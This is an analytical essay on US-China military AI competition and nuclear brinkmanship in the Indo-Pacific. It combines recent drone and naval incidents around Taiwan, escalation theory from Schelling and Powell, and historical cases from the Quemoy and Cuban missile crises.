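# Military AI Competition Between the United States and China and the Risk of Brinkmanship in the Indo-Pacific

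## The United States, China and the places where their forces meet

The United States and China are both adding artificial intelligence (AI) and uncrewed vehicles to their armed forces, which operate close to each other in the western Pacific around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and near Japan. Both states have nuclear weapons, and they disagree about who owns, or may pass through, much of the sea and airspace there. That leaves room for brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side back down.

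On the afternoon of 3 December 2026, a Chinese TB-001, a drone that can both scout and attack, flew from the East China Sea through the gap of roughly 110 kilometres between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island. It continued to the waters off Ishigaki, then returned by the same route. Japan sent up fighters in response. The details come from the Japan Joint Staff's *中国軍機の動向について* (2026), a notice on Chinese aircraft movements. The same office had announced two drone flights through the gap on 11 November, in *中国機の動向について* (2026), and three on 27 November, in *推定中国機の動向について* (2026). It could identify the aircraft in four of those five flights only as "presumed" Chinese.

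No US ship appears in these notices, but US ships do use the waters around Taiwan. The destroyer USS John Finn sailed through the Taiwan Strait on 16 and 17 January with Chinese forces following it, according to Reuters' *China's Military 'Monitors' US Vessels Transiting The Taiwan Strait* (2026). On 29 November the same ship entered the South China Sea escorting the only US aircraft carrier based in the region, which was returning from the Arabian Sea, according to Ellis-Jones's *USS George Washington Heading Home After Combat Deployment To The Middle East* (2026). A hypothetical encounter could combine these separate events, with the John Finn in the Yonaguni gap, the drone overhead and a Japanese fighter closing in.

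Nobody in this encounter is sure what the others will do. The Japanese pilot cannot tell whether the drone is taking photographs or passing the destroyer's position to a missile unit on the mainland. Either is plausible. *Japan Intercepts Chinese WZ-7 High-Altitude Drones Flying Through Miyako Strait* (Satam, 2026) notes that Chinese state media have described the WZ-7, a high-altitude jet drone, and similar aircraft as giving targeting support to the army, the navy and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. The destroyer's captain does not know whether the pilot would shoot. The drone's operator, at a console far away, sees two foreign forces and has to guess whether they are acting together.

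### Taiwan, the South China Sea and the East China Sea

Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, as Chinese territory. Taiwan's government rejects the claim. In June 2026 its minister for mainland affairs, Chiu Chui-cheng, told foreign correspondents that there was "no room for compromise" (MarineLink, *Chinese Advanced Aircraft Carrier Passes Through Sensitive Taiwan Strait*, 2026).

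China backs its claim to Taiwan with frequent military activity. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) uses Taiwanese defence ministry figures to count 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November, the most in any month of 2026 but well under the 402 of November 2025. Of these flights, 137 crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait that both sides once mostly respected. On four days China flew what the ministry calls joint combat readiness patrols, each with fighters, radar aircraft and drones. The tempo seems to follow politics. Flights fell to about four a day in the week of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meetings in Shenzhen, and the ministry counted none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. One month is thin evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that Beijing can adjust the pressure when it chooses.

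China is also putting pressure on Taiwan at sea. In June it began sending coast guard ships along Taiwan's east coast, which Taipei regards as an attempt to create the impression that China has jurisdiction there. The US State Department objected that Taiwan had peacefully administered these waters for more than 70 years, according to CNA's *US says China's maritime actions off Taiwan 'deeply destabilising'* (2026).

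The United States deliberately leaves both Beijing and Taipei unsure whether it would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. It ended its defence treaty with Taipei after recognising the People's Republic in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed that year, provides for the supply of defensive weapons and makes it US policy to keep the capacity to resist force against the island, but it does not oblige US forces to fight. The US military treats the Taiwan Strait as international water and airspace. The Jerusalem Post's *Ahead of Xi-Trump to meeting, US Navy P-8A Poseidon flies* reports that a US patrol plane flew through the strait in August, shortly before a planned meeting of the two presidents. Connell, however, found no transit by an allied warship in November.

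China claims nearly all of the South China Sea, where Taiwan, the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei have overlapping claims. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights there had no legal basis, and Beijing rejects the ruling. The United States claims no territory in the sea but insists on free passage. Its 1951 mutual defence treaty with the Philippines covers armed attacks on Philippine forces, government vessels and aircraft, and since 2019 US governments have said explicitly that this includes attacks in the South China Sea.

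These positions came into conflict on 20 October 2026, when the USS Charleston sailed close to Sabina Shoal in the Spratly Islands. A month earlier, a Chinese coast guard vessel had rammed a Philippine boat near the same shoal, according to the Philippine Coast Guard; China blamed the Philippine side. Reuters' *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (2026) reports that the last known US mission of this kind in the South China Sea had taken place more than a year before. China's navy sent forces to follow the ship, and its spokesperson claimed "indisputable sovereignty" over the islands and surrounding waters in a statement published in Xinhua's *Chinese navy tracks U.S. warship near Nansha Qundao* (2026). A Philippine military spokesperson replied that no country may demand prior permission for lawful transit.

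Taiwan holds two outposts in the South China Sea, Taiping and Pratas. Taiping is the largest of the Spratlys. Two Chinese ships entered its prohibited waters for the first time on 11 June and stayed for 15 minutes, according to Space War's *Taiwan says Chinese ships entered waters of disputed South China Sea island*. Pratas is a lightly defended island between southern Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Taiwan Relations Act names only the main island of Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, so the American position is even vaguer on these outposts than on Taiwan itself. That may make them attractive places for China to probe. After a Chinese drone flew over Pratas at dawn on 17 January, the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, January 23, 2026* (2026) judged that Beijing had probably picked the island to test Taiwan's response without causing unwanted escalation.

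The main territorial dispute in the East China Sea is over the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, northeast of Taiwan, which Japan administers and both China and Taiwan claim. The United States takes no position on who owns them, but its 1960 treaty with Japan covers all territory under Japanese administration, and successive US governments have confirmed that this includes the Senkakus. Japan would also find it hard to stay out of a war over Taiwan because it hosts the large US bases nearest to the island. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. China reacted angrily and has since kept more ships nearby, as Defense News' *China has ‘normalized’ naval presence near Japan since political spat of 2025* (2026) describes. China's air force is also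 active in the area, and the drone flight off Yonaguni took place on the same day as the news in *China Conducts Combat Readiness Air Patrol over East China Sea* (2026).

The result is a little odd. Washington's clearest obligations attach to uninhabited rocks and Philippine government boats, and its vaguest to the island most likely to cause a large war. (Even the treaties only require each party to meet the danger in line with its own constitution, so none of them makes war automatic.)

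A war over any of these places would be between nuclear powers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China had about 600, with China adding roughly 100 a year. The United States has a secure second-strike capability, meaning its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. Many analysts think China is expanding its smaller force at least partly to ensure that it has the same capability.

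### What AI does in a military

"Military AI" covers many different uses. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed 343 Chinese equipment contracts and found seven areas of AI investment, ranging from maintenance forecasts to automatic target recognition. Stokes (2024) cited that count in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. Five functions matter most in a crisis.

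Sensing and analysis is the least dramatic of them, but most of the others depend on it. Software sorts through far more radar tracks, satellite images, sonar data and intercepted signals than human analysts could read, and flags what looks important, such as a submarine missing from its pier or a radar that has just switched on.

A decision-support system uses those findings to analyse, predict or recommend, while a person still formally makes the decision. It might estimate where the Charleston will be in an hour and rank ways to intercept it. Chinese military experts have written of a "command brain" that would help officers plan operations. Stokes expected Beijing to be slow to use such software for political or nuclear decisions, because the technology was immature and Communist Party leaders insist on tight control.

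Uncrewed systems are vehicles with nobody aboard. A pilot on the ground may steer an uncrewed aircraft for the whole flight, or software may do nearly all of the flying. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most drones over the Taiwan Strait need not meet that definition, while a gun mounted on a ship's deck can. In February 2024, Stokes saw no sign of meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in China's lethal forces, but that judgement is nearly three years old and the field changes quickly.

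In cyber operations, AI helps to find software flaws, break into networks and defend them, and one possible target is the opponent's own AI. These uses are directly relevant to how China plans to fight. Stokes described a Chinese concept called "multidomain precision warfare", in which Chinese forces would attack the satellites, communications and supply systems that US forces need to work together, instead of fighting ship against ship. Only computers can analyze information fast enough to find those weak points during a battle.

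Much of this is software, which satellites cannot photograph. A rival can count the drones on an airfield but has to guess what they can do on their own. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a report from CNAS, the Washington think tank where Stokes works, listed five ways military AI could raise the risk of war: a Chinese edge built up from many separate improvements, effects on decisions and information, autonomous uncrewed systems, reconnaissance, and command and communications. These are arguments about what could happen, written for US policymakers.

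### Approving an attack and stopping one

People who work on these weapons distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from a human "on the loop", who can only stop one. If the person does nothing, the attack can go ahead only in the second case.

Some weapons fire only if a person approves the shot, while others fire unless a person vetoes it. Suppose a ship's defence system detects an incoming object and the crew has fifteen seconds to respond. If the officer in charge hesitates, a system that needs approval does not fire and the ship may be hit by a real missile, whereas a system that allows only a veto fires at what may turn out to be a drone with a broken radio link. Jamming has the same effect as hesitation, since a drone that loses contact with its operator holds its fire if it needs approval and attacks if it doesn't. Navies accepted the veto arrangement decades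 ago for guns like the American Phalanx, which can track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically because people are too slow. Such weapons still count as autonomous, since they need no further human action to attack.

Formal approval by a human in the loop can also be a weaker check than it looks. An officer with a few seconds, and no information except what the software displays, may simply agree with it. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

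### The words for threats and escalation

Deterrence is using a threat to keep a rival from doing something it has not yet done. Examples include Beijing's standing threat to use force if Taiwan declares formal independence and the US treaty with the Philippines. Compellence is using a threat to make a rival do something or undo what it has done, as when China's military shadowed the Charleston and demanded that the United States "immediately cease such activities". Scholars generally find compellence harder to achieve than deterrence, because a state that gives in has to back down in public, while a deterred state can pretend it never meant to act.

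Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even when war seems near. If Chinese commanders believed they could destroy the aircraft at air bases on Okinawa before they took off, and US commanders believed they could destroy the Chinese missile launchers first, each side would have a reason to strike early and stability would be poor. A plan that depends on cutting the enemy's communications early creates a similar incentive.

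A crisis can also escalate without anyone choosing war. Some escalation is deliberate, like China's decision in June to send its coast guard along Taiwan's east coast. Inadvertent escalation starts when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee the effect on its rival. The Pratas flight could have led to this. China's military described it as routine and "completely legitimate" training, Yang reported in the *South China Morning Post*, while Taiwan's defence ministry called it "provocative and irresponsible" (Arab News, *Taiwan says Chinese drone made ‘provocative’ flight over South China Sea island*, 2026). If the garrison had mistaken the drone for a landing force's scout and opened fire, a flight meant as a test would have started a fight. Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended. In July 2016, a Taiwanese navy crew mistakenly fired an anti-ship missile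 towards the Chinese side of the strait during a drill, killing the captain of a Taiwanese fishing boat.

All of these dangers are older than military AI, and in principle the technology could ease some of them. Better sensors might have shown the Pratas garrison that no landing force was coming, and losing a drone creates no pressure to avenge a dead pilot. The questions are therefore whether competition in military AI gives leaders in Washington and Beijing new reasons or new means to go to the brink, and whether it weakens their control over events once they are there.

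## What brinkmanship is and how a shared risk becomes a threat

Suppose Washington warned Beijing that it would launch nuclear weapons if the Chinese coast guard rammed one more Philippine boat. Beijing would not believe the threat, because China could destroy American cities in retaliation and no president would accept that loss over a boat. Nearly every threat of nuclear war between states with a second-strike capability has the same weakness, because carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation.

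*The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), gives the usual account of how states can frighten each other even when war would ruin both. A state cannot credibly promise to choose mutual ruin, but it can do something that might lead there against its will. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The word "brinkmanship" was then only a few years old. Adlai Stevenson, a Democratic politician, had used it in 1956 to mock Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had described getting to the verge of war without going in as a "necessary art". Schelling defined it more strictly as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", where the state creating the risk does not fully control it.

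Schelling pictured two climbers roped together on a curved slope above a chasm. The slope gets steeper further down, and neither climber knows exactly where he will slip. A climber who takes a few steps down can threaten his partner without having to prove that he wants to die, because the partner only has to see that they could both fall by accident. If the ground were flat up to a sharp edge, a climber could stand there safely and threaten to jump, but his partner would not take the threat seriously.

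In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This works only because some speeds make a crash possible but not certain. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. The driver is also in danger until the hitchhiker understands and complies, so the speed can't be too high. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) make the general point that threats sometimes fail or are carried out by mistake, which pushes a sensible state towards the smallest threat that will work. If a threat were certain to work, it could be as terrible as the state liked, because nobody would ever carry it out.

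Schelling thought the element of chance came mostly from the ordinary workings of government. Leaders act on incomplete reports and false alarms. A cabinet's hurried decision can depend on who is in the room, and officers far away may use authority that their leaders delegated to them in calmer times. A government can't raise the risk just by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something, such as sending troops or crossing a line that both sides used to respect, that leaves everyone a little less sure of keeping the crisis under control.

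Brinkmanship can be used to deter a rival or to compel one to act. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it and leaves them to decide whether to collide. Compelling a rival is harder, because the danger usually has to start before the rival complies and continue until it does. Schelling's example was a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance. Over ten weeks, the cumulative risk reaches nearly 10%, so the threat suits demands that a rival can meet quickly.

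### How much risk is worth running

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The philosopher Bertrand Russell criticized nuclear diplomacy in 1959 by comparing it to this game. Suppose winning is worth 10, swerving 0 and a crash −90. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. A driver who doesn't know what the other will do should go straight only if the chance that the other also goes straight is below 10%.

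A driver can improve the odds by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in plain view, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling (1966) used a phrase from accident law to describe this tactic, arguing that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its rival the "last clear chance" to stop.

Chicken leaves out the slippery slope, however. The drivers crash only if both choose to keep going, whereas the climbers can fall while both are trying to get back up. The political scientist Robert Powell built this into a series of mathematical models in which a state can either concede or take another step that adds to the chance of disaster. The basic calculation is short. Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *c* the value of conceding and *d* the cost of disaster. A state that expects its rival to yield, but has to run a risk *r*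 first, gets *w* with probability 1 − *r* and loses *d* with probability *r*. Pressing on beats conceding as long as (1 − *r*)*w* − *rd* is greater than *c*, so the highest risk worth running is

*r\** = (*w* − *c*) / (*w* + *d*)

With the numbers from the chicken game, *r\** is 10/100, or 10%. If the state cares three times as much about the dispute, so that *w* is 30, *r\** rises to 30/120, or 25%. In this literature, resolve means the highest risk of disaster a state will accept before it concedes, and *r\** measures it for a state that is sure its rival will give way. Military strength affects *r\** only by changing *w*, *c* or *d*, so a weaker state that cares more can outlast a stronger one.

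Few leaders can be sure that a rival will give way. Suppose the state with *w* = 30 thinks its rival will yield only half the time, and plans to concede if the rival doesn't. Its average gain from surviving the risk is then 15, so the highest risk it will accept drops from 25% to 15/105, or about 14%. Doubt about the rival has cut its tolerance almost in half, though what it wants hasn't changed. Both sides therefore know that looking stubborn is very valuable, because it lowers the risk the other will accept.

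Risk also accumulates. Five steps that each carry a 3% chance of disaster add up to about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵), which is just inside the limit for this doubtful state. A sixth raises the total to almost 17%, so a government that planned the whole crisis in advance would stop at five. A government that decides one step at a time might not, because the danger it has already survived no longer affects its choice. With these values, it would accept another 3% risk whenever the step brings more than about a 9% chance that the rival backs down. A leader can therefore end up running a total risk that he would have rejected on the first day. Schelling warned of the related mistake of concluding, after surviving one round of Russian roulette, that the game is safe.

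If each state knew how much risk the other would accept, the one with the lower limit would see that it was going to lose and would not start a crisis. In Powell's models, crises happen largely because neither side knows the other's limit. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) treats a crisis as bargaining between states that are each unsure of the other's resolve. Each further step a state takes is evidence of its resolve, because a state that cared little would probably have quit by then. But a bluffing state knows this too, and may take an extra step to look more resolved than it is.

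The state with more resolve tends to prevail under these conditions, but not always. The doubtful state above, whose doubts have reduced its *r\** from 25% to 14%, might face a rival for whom winning is worth 20, which gives the rival an *r\** of about 18%. If the rival is confident that the doubtful state will fold, it will hold out to 18%, and the doubtful state will concede first even though it cares more. These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody can measure *w* or *d* for a real dispute over Taiwan. But in a real crisis, too, a change in beliefs can decide the outcome as easily as a change in interests.

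### Adding military force

For a long time, the theory largely left out the ships and troops that governments actually send. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, assumed that sending more force makes a state more likely to win the local fight but also raises the risk that the fight turns into something much worse. One result is that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. Powell also put into mathematical form the "stability-instability paradox", the old worry that if both sides feel sure a small fight cannot become a nuclear war, they will find small fights easier to start.

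*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion, using a model in which the danger grows the longer a war lasts. A war can end at any moment, either conventionally or in a nuclear exchange. The nuclear ending arrives at a constant rate *n*, and the conventional ending at a rate of α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the general pace. Lopsided wars therefore finish sooner. With illustrative values of 0.2 for *n* and 1 for α, an even contest has a 4.8% chance of going nuclear, compared with 1.8% when one side has a 90% chance of winning.

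Fear of nuclear war can therefore give a state a reason to hit hard and finish quickly. Schram uses this to explain the Soviet repression of Hungary in 1956, which theories that predict restraint explain badly. The model also implies that a defender may need larger conventional forces than it would in a world without nuclear weapons, because the added danger makes the defender less willing to fight at all. If that is right, Taiwan's defenders cannot count on the risk of nuclear war to reduce the conventional forces they need. Schram leaves to later research whether a larger opening attack, or faster decisions, would themselves make nuclear escalation more likely. That possibility is hard to ignore in a war between the United States and China, since a fast campaign would probably begin with attacks on the other side's communications.

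Another explanation of coercion relies much less on the risk of events getting out of control. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional operation that would succeed while staying below the level of escalation the state wants to avoid. If most successful coercion works this way, a state gains more from precise, controllable forces than from a reputation for recklessness.

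### Where brinkmanship shades into other things

Deterrence by denial means persuading an attacker that the attack would fail. Sea mines and anti-ship missiles on Taiwan's coast do this, and they would do it just as well if nuclear weapons did not exist. A battery of American anti-ship missiles on a Philippine island near Taiwan is harder to classify. It could sink part of an invasion fleet, which is denial, but destroying it would also kill Americans and might start a much larger war. If the missiles did not work and Beijing knew it, any restraint that remained would come from the shared risk of that larger war.

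Gradual encroachment means taking something in steps that are each too small to be worth a fight. It works best when no step seems dangerous, whereas brinkmanship works only if the other side sees the danger. China's coast guard patrols off eastern Taiwan look like encroachment. The ramming that Manila reported near Sabina Shoal could be either. It was a rough kind of encroachment if a Chinese captain only wanted the boat gone, but brinkmanship if Beijing wanted Manila to fear that sailors would die and that it would have to call on Washington under their defence treaty. Outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind it, and Beijing may have wanted both results.

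A bluff is a threat that its maker would not carry out, and it fails once the rival realises this. Brinkmanship can still work when everybody knows that nobody wants a war. Schelling criticised the idea that a state should "keep the enemy guessing" about whether it will fight, because the enemy may guess that it would rather not. The enemy is really left guessing only if the state has become so entangled that it isn't sure itself. President Nixon's bomber alert of October 1969 combined a bluff with real danger. Nixon wanted Moscow and Hanoi to think he might do anything, though he was largely pretending. Pauly and McDermott (2023) recount in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that two of the B-52s flew so close to each other that a classified report later called the operation unsafe.

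A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it thinks its rival is about to strike, not to win a concession. Schelling's example is a householder with a gun who comes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Suppose China blinded a few American satellites on the first day of a blockade of Taiwan. That would weaken US forces in case of war and warn Washington that worse could follow. Chinese leaders might intend only the warning, but an American commander who had just lost sight of China's missile launchers would find it hard to see the attack as only a warning.

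A government that orders its pilots to fly dangerously close to foreign aircraft is engaging in brinkmanship, even if any resulting collision is an accident. The case is harder to classify when a government never gave such an order but learns that its pilots are flying this way and lets them continue because the results suit it.

### Does it work?

Laid out in steps, the argument that brinkmanship works depends on five claims:

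1. Neither side would choose disaster, so a plain threat to choose it is not credible.
2. A state can raise the chance of disaster without choosing it.
3. The rival notices the added risk and fears it.
4. The two sides have different limits, and the one with the lower limit usually gives way first.
5. Giving way ends the danger.

Few people dispute that a threat of suicide is hard to believe, but Schelling's claim that a state can raise the risk of disaster without choosing it is easier to challenge. If two ships collide, some leader still has to decide to use nuclear weapons first, and rational leaders who remain in control will decide not to. Powell made this objection in 1985. He argued that when limited actions stay limited, the threat depends on an irrational act, and if that act is implausible, there is no real risk of disaster.

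Pauly and McDermott reply that chance does not have to replace choice, because the people choosing are unpredictable. They accept that an accident will not usually carry the climbers all the way down. It drops them onto a ledge, hurt and frightened, and one of them then has to decide whether to climb or jump. They identify three ways in which this decision can go wrong:

- **Accidents.** A mechanical failure or a stray shot puts a leader in a situation that he did not plan for, and he may overreact.
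- **Self-control.** A leader may panic, want revenge or misread a false alarm.
- **Control of others.** An officer may act without permission, or a limited attack may cross a line that the attacker did not know about, in which case the rival decides what happens next.

A leader can deliberately increase any of these, for example by sending more forces closer to the rival or by delegating more authority to commanders. Each side can then fear that the other will choose irrationally while believing itself to be sensible. This argument seems right, and it removes an assumption that Schelling arguably did not need, since his own account of imperfect government already included panic and misjudgement. The evidence is weaker than the logic. Pauly and McDermott draw on experiments about anger, fear and overconfidence, and on episodes from Alexander the Great's siege of Tyre to the Cuban missile crisis.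 These show that people under pressure act rashly, but they rarely show a government backing down because it feared that its rival would act rashly.

Some scholars even doubt that states slide into major wars against their wishes. A contribution to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a scholarly exchange on international security, points out that Schelling's strategy assumes inadvertent war is a strong possibility. If leaders who go to war nearly always choose to, brinkmanship is much less likely to lead to inadvertent war than Schelling thought, which would make it safer but also less frightening.

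The rival also has to perceive the risk, and Pauly and McDermott's own material suggests that leaders may not. They describe leaders as prone to an "illusion of control", overconfident about winning and inclined to see an opponent as more united and disciplined than it is. A leader like that will underestimate how easily things could go wrong, so the danger does not scare him into a concession, even though it is as high as ever. He may also assume that a stray missile was fired on orders from the top. Emotions matter too, because fearful people avoid risks, while angry people seek them and expect to win. A close pass by a fighter jet might therefore make a government more cautious or just make it furious.

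Brinkmanship also depends on the target believing that giving way will end the danger. Nixon's attempt to seem capable of anything could have undermined that belief, because such a leader might attack even after getting what he asked for, which leaves the target no reason to concede. Hanoi instead concluded that Nixon was calculating and trying to manipulate it. To succeed at brinkmanship, a leader needs a reputation for being hard to restrain during the crisis but reliable afterwards.

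Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied just over 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that states with nuclear weapons got their way no more often than states without them. They argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks on the homeland but poor tools for taking things from others, because the consequences of using them would far outweigh a modest stake. They have also called brinkmanship a "myth", arguing that leaders in a crisis generally try to keep control rather than give it up.

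Matthew Kroenig disagrees. He compared arsenals across 52 pairs of opponents from 20 nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal won more often. In his view, a state that can destroy many of its rival's weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and will therefore run more risk. In the formula, too, reducing the expected harm raises the risk a state will accept. If *w* is 30 and *d* falls from 90 to 45, *r\** rises from 25% to 40%. But 90 may be far too low a value of *d* for a nuclear war. If *d* is 9,000, halving it still doubles *r\**, but only from about 0.3% to 0.7%, and it is hard to believe that any leader could tell those apart during a crisis. Pauly and McDermott compare Kroenig's stronger state to a climber who wants to cut the rope before pushing the other off. They ask what happens if the knife is too blunt, or if the other climber sees it and acts first.

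The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, since one counts explicit demands against all kinds of targets and the other compares winners and losers among nuclear-armed states. Both are subject to selection effects, which *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald 2019) lists among the standard difficulties of the field, because states choose which crises to enter. If a government quietly gives way because it fears a confrontation, no crisis occurs, so the data leave out some of the most effective threats. Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are, because a state may issue a demand only when it already expects the target to comply. Twenty crises is also a very small sample, and several of the 52 pairs come from the same crisis.

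Pauly and McDermott respond to the charge that brinkmanship is a myth by arguing that scholars have looked for chance in the wrong place, and that it is present even when leaders are trying to stay in control. They may be right, but every crisis involves some chance, so this makes the theory too easy to confirm. A crisis counts as brinkmanship only if a government raised the risk on purpose, and the tactic worked only if the other side conceded because of that risk, rather than because it was about to lose the local fight or had received a decent offer. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these reasons using records of what leaders said to each other at the time, but not using tables of wins and losses.

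## What past crises show about going to the brink

Such records are fairly good for Cuba in 1962 and for American decisions in the Taiwan crises of the 1950s. They are much thinner for recent events and for Chinese decisions in any period. The same four questions still apply to every case: what each side demanded, how it raised the risk, how much control its leaders kept, and who gave way and why.

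### Quemoy and Matsu, 1954–55 and 1958

When the Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and fled to Taiwan, they kept garrisons on a few islands just off the mainland. Quemoy, now usually called Kinmen, is two miles from the port of Xiamen, and the Matsu islands are ten miles from Fuzhou. Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy in September 1954, while Washington was openly discussing a defence treaty with the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek. Beijing wanted to take the islands and discourage the treaty.

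Washington signed the treaty anyway, and in January 1955 Congress authorised President Eisenhower to defend Taiwan and the offshore islands. The administration would not say publicly which islands it would fight for. It privately promised Chiang that it would defend Quemoy and Matsu if he gave up the Dachen Islands farther north, according to *The Taiwan Straits Crises*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* recounts that by March, Dulles was telling Eisenhower that defending Quemoy and Matsu would require atomic weapons, and that Eisenhower agreed.

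The crisis ended in April, when China's premier, Zhou Enlai, used a conference of Asian and African states in Bandung, Indonesia, to offer talks. American officials believed that their nuclear threats had prevented escalation, according to RECNA, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Nagasaki University. Outrider's *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58* gives almost the opposite account, in which anxious allies pushed Eisenhower into the talks that Mao had wanted. Soviet pressure and Chinese domestic politics may also explain why the crisis ended. Washington was certainly practising brinkmanship by March, but the evidence that Beijing stopped because of it is weak.

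On 23 August 1958 Chinese gunners fired some 40,000 shells at Quemoy, and then kept supply ships from landing. Beijing seems to have thought that Washington might let the island fall or make Chiang evacuate it. Senior American officials had never seriously considered either, but they had failed to tell Beijing so. This was partly because Secretary of State Dulles had been on holiday for most of the previous two weeks, and nobody else below the president felt able to issue the warning.

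From 7 September, American warships escorted Nationalist supply ships to within three miles of Quemoy. Chinese gunners now had to decide whether to risk hitting an American vessel, which is very close to Schelling's later advice about leaving the other side the last clear chance to avoid a collision. Mao ordered them to fire only on Nationalist ships. The first convoy landed without trouble, but heavy fire kept the second from unloading anything, and for weeks American officials were unsure whether they could break the blockade. Landing methods and parachute drops slowly improved. On 6 October China announced a one-week ceasefire on condition that the escorts stopped, and it later settled into shelling only on odd-numbered days. (The Office of the Historian credits the resupply effort with an "abrupt end" to the bombardment, which makes a doubtful month sound tidier than it was.)

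Both governments kept fairly tight control of their own forces. Washington worried more about Chiang, who wanted to bomb the mainland and seemed to want to drag the United States into a large war, so it hid some of its plans from him. Eisenhower kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself, and his officials disagreed about what he would do. The military chiefs thought that nuclear strikes on the mainland would eventually be necessary, but Walter Robertson, the State Department's senior official for East Asia and a noted hawk, said that the United States would of course never use nuclear weapons first, according to a colleague's memoir in CIMSEC's *Working with Dulles*. Since senior American officials did not know whether Eisenhower would use nuclear weapons, Beijing could hardly have judged how serious the threat was.

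The 1958 crisis fits the theory better than the previous one. The United States raised the risk in steps, and China gave up on taking Quemoy, though it may have stopped because the blockade was failing. Washington also exaggerated the stakes, which raised its tolerance for risk. Its top officials came to equate losing Quemoy with the collapse of the whole American position in the western Pacific. In the formula for *r\**, a loss that large makes almost any risk seem better than conceding.

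### Cuba, October 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He demanded their removal and ordered a naval "quarantine" to stop further weapons deliveries. The United States put its nuclear bombers one step below readiness for war and gathered troops in Florida for an invasion. These steps were all deliberate, and they were compellence because the missiles were already in Cuba.

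Kennedy did not know how dangerous an invasion of Cuba would have been. Soviet nuclear warheads were on the island from 4 October to 1 December 1962, and US intelligence never detected them there, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. Some of the warheads were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against a landing force.

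On 27 October the danger grew in ways that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ordered. A Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. According to HistoryNet, Soviet forces had orders to hold their fire unless attacked, but some commanders thought this let them shoot if they sensed an attack coming. Two deputy commanders in Havana, Leonid Garbuz and Stepan Grechko, could not reach their superior and gave the order to fire without asking Moscow. Ivanov and Malinovsky told Khrushchev the next day that the unit had fired to keep the plane's photographs out of American hands (*Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*, 1962). Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the missile site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy decided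 to wait.

On the same day, another U-2 lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. It was missing for an hour and a quarter before the Air Force told Kennedy or his defence secretary, according to research by the journalist Michael Dobbs in the National Security Archive's *Missing Over the Soviet Union* (2008). Fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, each carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles, according to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War documents. Ground crews had loaded these missiles because of the alert. Kennedy had approved the alert but had probably never considered that it would have this effect.

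During the Cuban Missile Crisis, US destroyers in the Atlantic dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) points out that the Navy did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but it apparently never reached the submarines. The signals were also rougher than Washington intended. One American lieutenant later recalled that his crew resented having only practice charges, so they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes and dropped those as well.

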